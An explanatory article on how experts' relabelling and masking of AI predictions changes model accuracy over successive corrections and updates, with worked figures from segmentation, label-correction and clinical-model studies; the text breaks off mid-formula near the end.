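# How experts' relabelling and masking of AI predictions affects accuracy over time

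## What does it mean for an expert to correct an AI's predictions?

Radiologists, ecologists, archivists and teachers often start from an AI system's prediction, such as an outline around a tumour, a species name for a photograph, a transcription of a letter or a mark for an essay. They check the prediction and change it where they think it is wrong. The change may affect only that output, or it may also alter the system that makes the next prediction. If it alters the system, the accuracy of later predictions depends partly on how well the expert corrected the earlier ones.

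*Streamlining the annotation process by radiologists of volumetric medical images* (Ryabtsev, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which radiologists correct a model's outlines of metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body) on scans of the liver, lungs and brain. A radiologist goes through each selected scan slice by slice, with the model's outlines laid over the image. The radiologist deletes each false lesion with one click inside it, redraws the wrong parts of a real lesion's border pixel by pixel, and draws in any lesions the model missed. The researchers then train a second model on the corrected scans and test it on scans not used in its training. If it does not do well enough, they repeat the procedure on the remaining scans.

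### The correction loop

Systems of this kind run through much the same cycle. Smith, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *RootPainter3D*, describe a program for outlining organs on CT scans, which they tried on the heart, and its steps are easy to follow:

1. The model makes a prediction. The physician draws a box around the heart, and the model labels every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) inside the box as heart or not heart.
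2. The software displays the prediction as a blue overlay on the scan.
3. The physician reviews the overlay and notices some of its errors, perhaps all of them.
4. The physician corrects what looks wrong, painting red over heart that the model missed and green over tissue that it wrongly included.
5. A click on "save and next" stores the marks in a folder shared with a server.
6. The server updates the model, training continuously on the stored marks. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a portion of the annotated images kept aside for that comparison.
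7. The next prediction comes from whichever version is then in place.

A correction round is one turn of this cycle, and the correction log records what the expert saw and changed. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, Sporring (2026) says the log should include the view on the screen, the model version behind it, any display settings that matter, the marks in order, and the occasions when the expert looked but marked nothing. A prediction may be unmarked because the expert accepted it, but the expert may also have never scrolled to that part of the scan, looked but missed an error, or seen the error and let it pass.

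### Training, testing and the reference standard

Corrections change the model through training. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with labels people have supplied, measures the disagreement as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times.

A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so researchers hold some cases back as a test set. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines test data in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* as data never shown to the algorithm during training. The UK government's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development guiding principles* also recommend that developers consider every source of dependence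 between the training and test sets, including shared patients and sites. If both sets contain scans of the same patient, the test could be too easy.

The test also needs a reference standard to compare against, which is the set of labels treated as true, such as a panel's verdict or a later test result. These are the best available answers, but they can be wrong. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* uses different procedures for its training and test labels. For the 14 training patients, a model drew the first outlines, junior doctors corrected them and expert radiologists finalised them. For the 8 test patients, two expert radiologists drew all the outlines from scratch and settled their disagreements by consensus, which kept any model's outlines out of the labels used for measurement.

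A classifier's accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the reference standard. Outlines rarely match exactly, so researchers measure how much they overlap, most often with the Dice score. This is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines that each cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them score 0.8, and identical outlines score 1.

### Relabelling and masking

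Relabelling replaces the model's predicted label, outline or score with the one the expert thinks is right. Masking removes something without putting an answer in its place, and the term covers three different operations. Output masking withholds or strikes out a prediction. Loss masking leaves chosen examples or pixels out of the loss so that they do not affect the weights; RootPainter3D does this with every voxel the physician left unpainted. Input masking marks parts of the input that the model should not rely on, such as a ruler beside a mole in a skin photograph.

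Experts can relabel some predictions and mask others in the same review. In *High-Dose Stereotactic Re-Irradiation of Recurrent High-Grade Gliomas*, clinicians checked a model's outlines of 35 brain lesions. They adjusted eight and excluded three from further analysis, because an accurate outline would have needed information from other scans.

On images, the same correction can be either relabelling or masking, depending on how training treats unlabelled pixels. When a radiologist deletes a false lesion, its pixels lose their label. If training counts every unlabelled pixel as healthy tissue, the deletion relabels those pixels as "no tumour here". If training skips unlabelled pixels, the deletion masks them and supplies no answer.

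### Where a correction goes

Many corrections change only the current output. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based autosegmentation* describes this kind of correction in online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff adapt the treatment plan to a new scan taken at the treatment session. Users review the model's contours and fix them by hand. A teacher who overrides one mark does something similar. On the assessment platform in *OASIS* (2026), an evaluator must review each score before it is final, and can override it and attach a comment if they disagree. The FDA calls a model "locked" if it always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. If a model is locked and nothing else carries the correction forward, the same error is likely to recur in the next similar case.

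A correction can also be stored in a memory or an add-on rule outside the model. The model's weights stay the same, but later predictions change because the system now draws on the new material. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) describes an example that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Two raters with surgical knowledge scored a sample of cases without seeing the model's scores. When both independently gave the same score and it differed from the model's, the researchers added the case to the scoring rubric as a new example. The exam-grading pipeline in *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) includes a verification step that writes a "Global Exclusion Rule" into the grading engine. Image models can work this way too. Sporring points to MultiverSeg, which keeps finished images and their outlines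 as context for later ones. An advantage of a written rule is that a person can read it and delete it if it turns out badly.

Training a model on experts' corrections, as in RootPainter3D and the procedure of Ryabtsev and colleagues, changes its weights, which can alter its predictions on cases that nobody corrected. However, a change to the weights does not always carry over to other cases. Sporring gives the example of BIFSeg, which adapts its weights to the one image the user is working on. The same correction can also both repair the outline on the screen and become training data. A correction matters for accuracy over time if it changes the prediction for the next case.

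### Delivered accuracy and model accuracy

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 100 of them are wrong. An expert reviews them all, fixes 60 of the errors and changes 10 correct predictions to wrong ones.

| What happened | Predictions | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, expert left it alone | 890 | 890 | 0 |
| Model right, expert spoiled it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
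| Model wrong, expert fixed it | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Model wrong, error remained | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

Delivered accuracy, the accuracy of the outputs after the expert has corrected them, is 95%. Model accuracy, the accuracy of the model's own predictions on new cases before any correction, is still 90%. Until someone updates the model, it will make about 100 errors in every thousand similar cases. An update may raise model accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, and delivered accuracy can't be used to predict which.

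The same sum works for other numbers. Let *a* be model accuracy, *d* the share of errors that the expert fixes and *s* the share of right answers that the expert spoils. Then

delivered accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*d* − *a* × *s*

which here is 0.90 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.95. If the expert gives the right answer for every error noticed, *d* is also the detection rate, the share of the model's errors that the expert notices and marks. Review helps only while the fixes outnumber the spoiled answers, and a better model leaves less to fix and more to spoil. With a model that is right 98% of the time, an expert with unchanged habits would fix 12 errors in a thousand and spoil about 11 right answers, for almost no gain.

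Someone might also score the model against the corrected outputs because they are already available. The expert changed 70 of the 1,000 predictions, so the model agrees with the corrected set on the other 930 and seems to be 93% accurate. This score counts the 40 errors the expert left unchanged as correct, and it counts the 10 correct predictions the expert made wrong as errors.

Which accuracy matters depends on who makes the decision. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, distinguish systems where the AI decides and people guide it from systems where a person decides and the AI assists. They argue that researchers too often evaluate only the AI and neglect the expert's contribution to the result. When a physician always makes the final decision, delivered accuracy is closer to what the patient receives. A hospital that plans to let the model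 run unattended one day needs to know model accuracy.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Some models attach a probability to each prediction. Such a model is calibrated, in the statistical sense, if those probabilities match observed frequencies. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model puts a patient's probability of breast cancer at 20%, then about 20 of every 100 patients with that prediction should have the disease. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) traces the idea to the forecasting puzzle of how to interpret a predicted probability when people only observe outcomes.

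A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 10% of a population is ill, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between patients. Poor calibration can sometimes be corrected without retraining the model. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) lists methods for this, such as Platt scaling, that adjust the model's output probabilities.

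People who build AI graders also use "calibration" more loosely, to mean adjusting a system until an expert is satisfied with it. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), "rubric calibration" means that instructors confirm scores on sample answers and add decision rules to the rubric. In *Human or AI?* (2025), the grader's "calibration" relied on its written instructions and ten pieces of student work that teaching assistants had already scored. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues use a more formal process in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). They revise an automated judge of AI-written news answers in rounds and compare it each time with a set of expert labels.

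A system can match an expert's judgments without stating any probabilities, and it can match those judgments while giving inaccurate probabilities, or the reverse. An automated grader might match its teacher on every sample essay, then report 99% confidence in its marks on new essays and be right about only 80% of them. A risk model might give excellent probabilities, but a doctor might still disagree with its advice because they would have acted at a lower threshold. It is safest to use "calibration" only for probabilities and "adjustment" for other corrections.

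### Convergence, personal judgment and hidden errors

Repeated correction converges if each round changes less than the one before and the model settles. Ryabtsev and colleagues stop when the model does well enough on independent test scans. Goldfarb and colleagues stop when the model's agreement with the experts no longer improves, or when it reaches the level of agreement among the experts themselves. A model may meet Goldfarb and colleagues' rule and still make errors that the experts share.

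A model corrected by one expert may learn that person's judgment rather than the task. A single physician made every correction in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. If that physician had habitually drawn one border of the heart too high, a model that learned the habit would still have needed fewer and fewer corrections. Goldfarb and colleagues try to guard against this by using panels of experts, with a majority vote when even a larger group cannot agree.

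Correction can also hide errors. A displayed prediction can pull the reviewer's judgment towards it (anchoring), and an error that survives review can enter the labels later used to train or test the model (label contamination). *AI-Generated Annotations Dataset for Diverse Cancer Radiology Collections* warns that reviewing radiologists may have overlooked some false positives, and that the corrected outlines are biased towards the model that drew them. In *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) describe a possible sign of this problem, in which an unchanged model's Dice score rises over time while radiologists spend less time adjusting its outlines. They suspect that the radiologists are relying too much on the AI. If the model is continually updated, the same two trends would also appear if it were improving. Telling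 over-reliance from improvement requires a blind audit, in which someone who has not seen the model's predictions checks randomly chosen cases.

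## How does a relabelled prediction change the model?

When an expert relabels a prediction, the correction log stores the input, the model's answer and the expert's answer. Developers can use these records to train a new model from scratch, to continue training the current one, or to train on the wrong and corrected answers together. They can also leave the weights unchanged and edit a memory of examples, or add a small classifier that overrides the model where it tends to fail. These methods differ in how many similar cases one correction fixes and in which other predictions it changes unintentionally.

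### Retraining from scratch

The most direct method is to add the corrected labels to the training set and retrain the model from scratch. One corrected case among thousands rarely changes the new model much, and it mainly affects predictions for similar inputs. *Learning From How Humans Correct* (Guo, 2021) gives the example of three very similar texts, two of which people have labelled as class A and one, wrongly, as class B. A model trained on all three will probably misclassify any new text that most resembles the mislabelled one.

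Guo tested relabelling on a commercial text classifier. A team labelled 2,040,000 items by hand and trained a model on 2,000,000 of them. The model's predictions disagreed with the human labels on 300,000 items, and people relabelled these while seeing both the original label and the prediction. Retraining on the new labels raised accuracy on the other 40,000 items, the test set, from 83.3% to 91.7%. However, people had revised the test labels in the same way, so the test was not independent of the first model. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 97.2% when measured instead by human judgements of 5,000 items from the full database.

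Retraining from scratch takes more computing than the other methods and requires the developer to keep all the old data. A slow update can still save time for the expert. Sporring cites Crayons, a 2003 program in which users painted examples to train a pixel classifier. Ten users took three to four minutes to reach the target with an algorithm that generalised well, and more than ten minutes with one that ran faster but generalised less well.

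### Active label correction

Experts can't recheck millions of labels, so it helps to show them the ones most likely to be wrong. In active label correction, a model trained on the flawed labels picks out the suspects. Taneja and Goel (2024), in *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?*, developed a version called ALC3. They started from three datasets that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, had labelled, and wanted to train small models to replace it. Each round has six steps:

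1. Train a model on the whole dataset, wrong labels included.
2. Where the model gives some label a probability above a high threshold, accept that label without asking anyone. The researchers set the threshold between 0.75 and 0.98, so that this step covered 3% to 6% of examples.
3. For each remaining example, compute *m* = 1 − *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model assigns to the current label *y* given the input *x*. Flag the examples with the highest *m*. The researchers flagged 2.5% of the dataset per round for two tasks and 5% for the other.
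4. Have the expert confirm or replace each flagged label.
5. Drop the remaining examples whose labels the model finds least probable, three times as many as the expert has just corrected. Skip this step if flagging finds errors no more often than random checking would.
6. Train a new model on the result.

The expert's labels are permanent. At the start of the next round, the program undoes the automatic corrections and restores the dropped examples, then uses the new model to decide again which labels to correct and which examples to drop, so a bad automatic correction doesn't have to last more than one round. The process stops when accuracy levels off or when most of the flagged labels turn out to be right.

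| Task | Training examples | Examples GPT-3.5 got wrong | Examples checked to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of an airline query | 4,952 | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Names of people, places and organisations in a sentence | 14,041 | 57.4% | 45% |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 104,743 | 15.1% | 12.5% |

The target was a score within one percentage point of a model trained on the datasets' original labels. ALC3 reached it with expert checks on 17% to 24% fewer examples than GPT-3.5 had mislabelled, because the program corrected or dropped some of the other errors itself. Taneja and Goel used the original labels in place of a human expert's answers, so every flagged error received the right label.

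The formula in step 3 works when a wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar examples. If GPT-3.5 mislabelled a whole group of similar examples in the same way, the model may learn the mistake and give the wrong label a high probability, so nobody checks it. Taneja and Goel's results suggest that such systematic errors reduce accuracy more than random ones. A model trained on the airline queries reached 97.2% accuracy when they scattered errors at random, in the same proportion as GPT-3.5's errors, but 84.0% with GPT-3.5's actual errors. Most of GPT-3.5's errors lay near the borders between classes, where they looked plausible.

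### Fine-tuning the current model

Fine-tuning starts from the current weights and continues training on the corrected cases, sometimes mixed with older ones. Because the model can already do most of the task, a few corrections can improve it considerably. Sporring describes a test of Cellpose 2.0, a program for outlining cells in microscope images. One annotator corrected the outlines on each image, and the program retrained before the next. Starting from a pretrained model, the annotator had to draw 167 and 158 cells by hand for two kinds of image, compared with 663 and 897 when all annotation came before training. Sporring notes that the pretraining and the repeated updates both contributed to this saving.

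A model uses the same weights for every input, so a change that fixes one case can cause errors in others. A model can also lose earlier abilities as it trains on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The risk is greatest when the new material is a narrow set of corrections and leaves out the old cases. *iSAGE* (2026), which describes a program for labelling satellite and aerial images, explains that correcting a false positive shifts the model's decision boundary, so the next round can reveal objects the model misses. The paper presents this as a way for the errors to balance out over several rounds, but that depends on the expert looking for the missed objects.

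### Training on the wrong and corrected labels together

Guo trained a second classifier that takes as input both the text and the first model's predicted label, including the wrong predictions that ordinary retraining discards. Its training target is the corrected label, so it can learn, for example, that when the first model predicts B for a certain kind of text, the correct label is usually A. The first model labels each new text, and the second classifier then receives the text and that label.

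This raised test accuracy from 91.7% to 92.5%, and accuracy in the human check from 97.2% to 97.7%. Relabelling itself had brought a gain about ten times as large. The second model also depends on the first model's mistakes. If a developer later updates the first model, those mistakes will change, and the second model may keep correcting errors that no longer occur.

Shaeri, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals*, also store the image, the wrong prediction and the corrected outline together. They fine-tune the model with a loss that has an extra term for corrected regions. The paper's formula for this term compares the model's new output only with the corrected label and does not use the wrong prediction, so in practice the term gives extra weight to the pixels the expert changed.

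### Spreading a correction to similar images

Shaeri and colleagues also apply a correction to images the expert has not opened. Their images show streets and open spaces, and a common error is to label something as sky because it is blue. When a user corrects a region, the program:

1. records the region's colours and texture;
2. searches the other images for the most similar regions;
3. applies the correction to the five best matches, if their similarity score is at least 0.85 and two kinds of evidence agree, namely the colours and the model's own internal description of the region;
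4. marks weaker matches for a person to confirm.

An extra term in the loss trains the model to give matched regions the corrected label. After users had corrected 50 images, the program was making 62% of the edits automatically. That figure includes all applied edits, whether or not they were right.

Matching by appearance is unreliable when appearance caused the error. Suppose a user relabels a blue building from "sky" to "building". The program stores a patch of blue, and the closest match in another image may be real sky. The second check is less useful than it seems, because its internal description comes from the same model that confused the two. If that model relied on colour, both checks will match the building to the sky because both are blue. Someone would need to check a sample of the automatic edits by hand before the edits entered the training data.

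### Editing a memory of examples

Some models keep examples in a store that people can edit directly. PatchCore, which looks for manufacturing defects, divides each image into 784 patches and keeps a selection of patches from normal products in a "memory bank". To score a new image, it measures how far each patch lies from its nearest neighbours in the bank and takes the largest distance. It marks the product as defective if the score is above a threshold.

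*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) corrects this detector without retraining it. When an inspector says that a flagged product is normal, the program adds the image's patches to the bank, which lowers the score of every later image with similar patches. The researchers measured the effect by AUROC, here the chance that the detector scores a random defective product above a random normal one. For toothbrushes, an average of about 13 reviews raised AUROC from 0.826 to 0.972 on images the inspector never reviewed.

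The same procedure left six of the 15 product categories flat or worse. Their banks already covered normal products well, and the extra patches disturbed correct decisions. The researchers then added only patches that were unusually far from anything in the bank. This removed the harm in five of the six categories, but "grid" still lost 0.031. Scores on the reviewed images kept rising even in the categories that were getting worse, so an inspector who watched only those images would have thought the corrections were working. The scores rose because the detector was comparing each corrected image with copies of that image's own patches.

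Missed defects were harder to fix. The program deleted the normal patches nearest to the defect, but this didn't help with toothbrushes. When the researchers aimed the deletions at the patch that had set the score, AUROC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55, because normal products now looked abnormal too. The simulated inspector's labels were always right, but a real inspector who passes a defective product as normal could add up to 784 patches to the bank. That is about ten times the 78 patches it holds when built from only ten images.

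### Adding a classifier that overrides the model

In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) warn that retraining can introduce new mistakes and damage existing skills. They propose leaving the model unchanged and adding a "corrector", which combines a small classifier that recognises situations where the model is likely to be wrong with a new rule for handling them. If more errors turn up, developers can add another corrector on top of the first. A correction affects only the inputs that the classifier picks out, although these may include some that the model had right.

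Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues built a simpler version that accepts or rejects each answer without replacing it (*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, 2024). For each class, it reduces the model's internal description of an image to one number and rejects the answer if that number falls below a cut-off. They set the cut-off to reject a chosen share of known errors, between 78% and 96% depending on the class. They also proved an upper limit on the share of errors that should get past the cut-off.

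They tested it on photographs of broken Roman pottery, which a network had to sort into five vessel forms. The network alone was right on about 42% of 887 test images. With the corrector, the system answered for only 157 images and was right on 108 of them, or 69%. It rejected the other 730, including roughly 260 that the network had classified correctly, so an archaeologist would still have to sort most of the collection by hand. For two of the five forms, the corrector let through more errors than the proven limit allows. The researchers attribute this to the small number of errors in the test for those forms, only 12 and 15. They also used the same data to design the corrector and to set its cut-offs, which broke an assumption of the proof.

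### Why a better model can break predictions that were right

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and an update fixes 60 errors but breaks 30 correct predictions. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but that figure doesn't show the 30 new errors, which researchers call negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) traces them partly to small margins, where the model scores its chosen answer only slightly above the runner-up. A slight shift in the decision boundary can then change the answer, even on a case nobody corrected.

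Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied such flips in new versions of language models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, and its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and 10 to 17 of those went wrong after the update. That is at least 8% in every case. The researchers looked for warning signs that would identify risky cases, so that a system could send them back to the old model. No single sign worked best across all tasks and updates. These updates came from the models' developers rather than from experts' corrections, but the same measure applies to both:

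negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ cases the old model got right

In the example above, this is 30 ÷ 900, or 3.3%. "Backwards trust compatibility" is the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right, here 96.7%. It matters to reviewers because they learn from experience which predictions need checking, and they may be slow to notice a new error on a kind of case that the model used to get right.

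Clinical risk models often rank patients without sorting them into "high" and "low" risk. For these, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, compare pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. A model orders a pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk, and its AUROC is the share of all pairs it orders correctly. Then

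rank-based compatibility = pairs both models order correctly ÷ pairs the old model ordered correctly

The worked example has 11 patients, who form 30 such pairs. The old model orders 26 correctly and the new one 28, but one of the new model's two errors is on a pair that the old model ordered correctly, so compatibility is 25/26. It could not have been lower than 24/26, because the new model makes only two errors. In general, if the old model's AUROC is *o* and the new one's is *u*, and *u* is at least as high as *o*, compatibility is at least (*o* + *u* − 1)/*o*. A more accurate new model can therefore get fewer of the old model's correct pairs wrong, but it can usually still get some wrong.

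Ötles and colleagues tested this on intensive-care records, using models that predict death in hospital. A standard update had a compatibility of 0.947, so it reversed about one in 19 of the pairs that the old model had ordered correctly. Adding a penalty for these reversals to the training loss raised compatibility to 0.966, or about one reversal in 29 pairs. AUROC fell by 0.009, which was within the margin of error.

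### How clinical predictions change with each update

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) followed a risk model through repeated updates, using about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, meaning more than three episodes of blood glucose above 250 mg/dL lasting at least three hours. The researchers split each of four datasets into six chronological batches and compared four ways of updating. They also measured "arbitrariness", which reflects how often models trained on different random samples of the same data disagree about a patient.

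| Update method | Average AUROC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Retrain on the latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Retrain on a random sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Retrain on all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

The ranges cover separate analyses by sex, age, family income and caregivers' education. Retraining the model on the latest batch was hardly better than not retraining it. A random sample of about the same size, drawn from all past batches, matched the full history on AUROC. This suggests that a developer who adds new corrections should keep some old cases in the training set, even if there isn't room for all of them.

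Between 0% and 7% of predictions changed from one update to the next. Bilionis and colleagues counted every change, including those that corrected an error, so this figure is not a negative flip rate. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income families compared with 3.6% from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older children compared with 1.3% of younger ones. Overall AUROC did not always reveal these differences. The new labels came from later glucose readings, so the experiment shows the effect of retraining on measured outcomes. Experts' corrections would also introduce the experts' own errors.

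### Is the old label overwritten or kept?

Overwriting a label is simple, but it rules out some of these methods. ALC3 needs the original labels to undo its automatic corrections, and Guo's paired training needs the first model's answer. A developer who finds that an update has broken good predictions also needs to know which labels changed since the previous version. *iSAGE* records each correction in a short, readable list of clicks, so anyone can compare two rounds and trace a label to the decision behind it.

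An old label may also have been correct under the rules at the time. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes an effort to relabel ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. The annotators kept finding cases that the instructions did not cover, and the team changed class names and definitions during the work. If a new label simply replaces the old one, nobody can tell whether the change corrected a mistake or followed a new definition.

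Keeping both versions creates a different problem if nothing shows which one applies. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked whether published corrections had reached public datasets used to train language models. In a dataset of European Union law, 1,989 of the 2,082 passages that had been officially corrected (95.5%) still contained the original error. One French text requires employers to keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected version requires two. In a random sample of 100 such errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. A scientific dataset contained about 12,200 retracted papers and didn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. An AI model did nearly all the reading and classification for the study, and several quality checks failed at the first attempt.

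Gracia then asked five language models 59 questions about corrected passages. When an answer matched one of the two versions of a passage, it matched the uncorrected one 45% of the time. Gracia did not show that these answers came from the datasets in the study. The models chose the corrected version 53% of the time when shown both side by side, little better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, they chose the corrected one 93% of the time, and the four larger models almost always did. This is a reason to keep the old label in a correction log, with a date and a note that it has been replaced. But Gracia added the dates and labels only to the questions and did not measure whether they would help in training data.

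## What does masking a prediction do, and what does it leave out?

An expert can often tell that a prediction is doubtful without knowing the right answer. Masking lets them act on that doubt, but its effect depends on what they mask. Hiding an output changes only what the user receives. Leaving a case out of the loss changes what the model trains on, and marking part of an input changes which evidence the model uses.

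### Withholding an output

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 100 of them are wrong. An expert masks the 150 that look least trustworthy, and 70 of those are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Delivered | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

After the expert masks 150 of the 1,000 outputs, the remaining 850 are 96.5% accurate, up from 90%. But coverage, the share of cases that receive an answer, falls to 85%, and users lose 80 correct answers. Masking raises accuracy if errors are more common among the masked outputs than in the whole set. Here, errors make up 47% of the masked outputs and 10% of the whole set. If the expert had masked 150 outputs at random, about 15 would have been wrong and accuracy would have stayed at 90%.

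Whether masking is worthwhile depends on what happens to the masked cases. If a person then does each one by hand, and each takes one unit of work, masking adds 150 units of work and avoids 70 errors. It is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about 2.1 units of work (150 ÷ 70). Coverage can also fall much further than in this example. The corrector for Roman pottery described in the previous section gave an answer for only 18% of the images.

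Masking predictions does not change the model. Developers could try to train on the masked predictions, but a mask carries less information than a new label. In a task with two classes, they might assume that the other class is correct. In the example, that would put a wrong label on 80 of the 150 masked cases.

Output masking also can't remove an error of omission, because there is no output to mask. *Affordance2Action* (2026) describes a robotics project in which people reviewed a model's outlines of object parts and could accept, correct or reject each one. In one set they rejected 4.4%. Reviewing an outline took 10.4 seconds, while drawing one from scratch took about 90. The reviewers also counted the regions the model had missed, which they would not have seen by inspecting only the proposed outlines.

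A program can do the masking too. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) describes a tool for labelling cell types in microscope images. In each batch, the program picks a random sample of cells, and an expert corrects any wrong labels among them. The program uses the expert's answers to adjust a setting for each cell type before the next batch. It labels some of the unreviewed cells itself and defers the rest, listing candidate labels for each deferred cell. Because the sample is random, its error rate is a fair estimate for the whole batch, whereas cases that an expert chooses to inspect may be unusually easy or unusually bad.

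### Leaving cases out of the loss

Loss masking changes the training itself. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if example *i* stays in training and 0 if the expert leaves it out. Then

masked loss = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ × ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ *m*ᵢ

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's prediction for input *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ is the label, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. In image segmentation, *i* counts pixels instead of whole images. An example with *m*ᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the loss, so training has no direct reason to change the model's answer for it, however bad that answer is.

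If experts mask the hard cases, the model trains on easier data than it will handle in use. Masking may still be justified, because a guessed label can be worse than none. Annotators who have to label every pixel must guess at blurred borders, and nobody can tell from the finished outline which borders are misplaced. Annotators who use *iSAGE* avoid these guesses by clicking only on pixels where the evidence is clear. But the model then gets no guidance at blurred borders, which it will still have to label in every new image.

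A few well-placed corrections can sometimes train a model as well as complete labels. Sporring reports a comparison from RootPainter, the program on which RootPainter3D is based. Two annotators worked on three datasets, spending the same time on sparse corrections as on complete outlines. When measurements from the resulting models were compared with reference measurements, R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.80 for sparse corrections and 0.75 for complete outlines, a difference that was not statistically significant.

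Researchers sometimes drop ambiguous cases from the test set as well. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained models to label people in photographs as male or female. They left out pictures where the person's gender was unclear, for example because of poor lighting or an obstructed view, so the accuracy they report applies only to the clearer photographs.

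### When does leaving cases out bias the model?

A model trained on the kept cases learns how often each label occurs among them. By Bayes' rule,

P(*y* | *x*, kept) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(kept | *x*, *y*) ÷ P(kept | *x*)

where P(*y* | *x*) is the true probability of label *y* for input *x*. If the chance of keeping a case depends only on the input, the last two factors are equal and cancel out. The kept cases then show the true relationship between input and label. This is the harmless case, in which exclusion is unrelated to the label, given the input. A developer might, for instance, drop half of all dark photographs at random. The model has fewer dark photographs to learn from, but their labels are not skewed. If the developer drops every dark photograph, the formula no longer applies to them, and the model can only extrapolate from bright ones.

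Excluding cases from training biases the model when the choice depends on the label as well as on the inputs the model sees. Suppose that 100 moles look alike to the model, and 20 of them are malignant. After reading the biopsy reports, a dermatologist drops 10 of the malignant ones as "atypical" and keeps all 80 benign ones. Only 10 of the remaining 90 are malignant, so the model learns a risk of 11% instead of 20%. Training on more cases chosen this way would reduce the random error in that estimate but not the bias.

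This can happen whenever the person who decides what to drop has information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history or a later test result. It can also happen when a program drops cases because their labels differ from the model's predictions. ALC3, the label-correction method described in the previous section, drops the examples whose labels the model rates least probable. This helps if most of those labels are wrong, but if they are right, it removes cases that could have corrected the model, at least for that round.

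Weighting can undo the bias when developers know the chance of keeping each case. In the mole example, the dermatologist kept half of the malignant moles, so counting each kept one twice restores the true figure of 20 in 100. A program that selects cases at random can record these chances, but an expert's choices are harder to reconstruct because, as Sporring points out, the correction log doesn't show how likely the expert was to notice and mark each error. Sporring also cites Farquhar and colleagues, who found that removing selection bias does not always improve the training of deep neural networks.

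### Marking what the model should not rely on

Neither relabelling nor loss masking helps when a prediction is right for a bad reason. In ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs, about half of the images of benign lesions contain a coloured patch. A model can do well on such images by learning that a patch means "benign", and it may then misclassify lesions photographed without one. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The expert has nothing to relabel, because the labels are correct, but can mark the patch as irrelevant.

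Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such marks into a training loss:

loss = Σₙ Σₖ −*y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- Σₙ Σₖ −*y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ rewards right answers. *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct class for example *n* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class. An example adds about 0.1 if the model gives the correct class 90%, and 2.3 if it gives it 10%.
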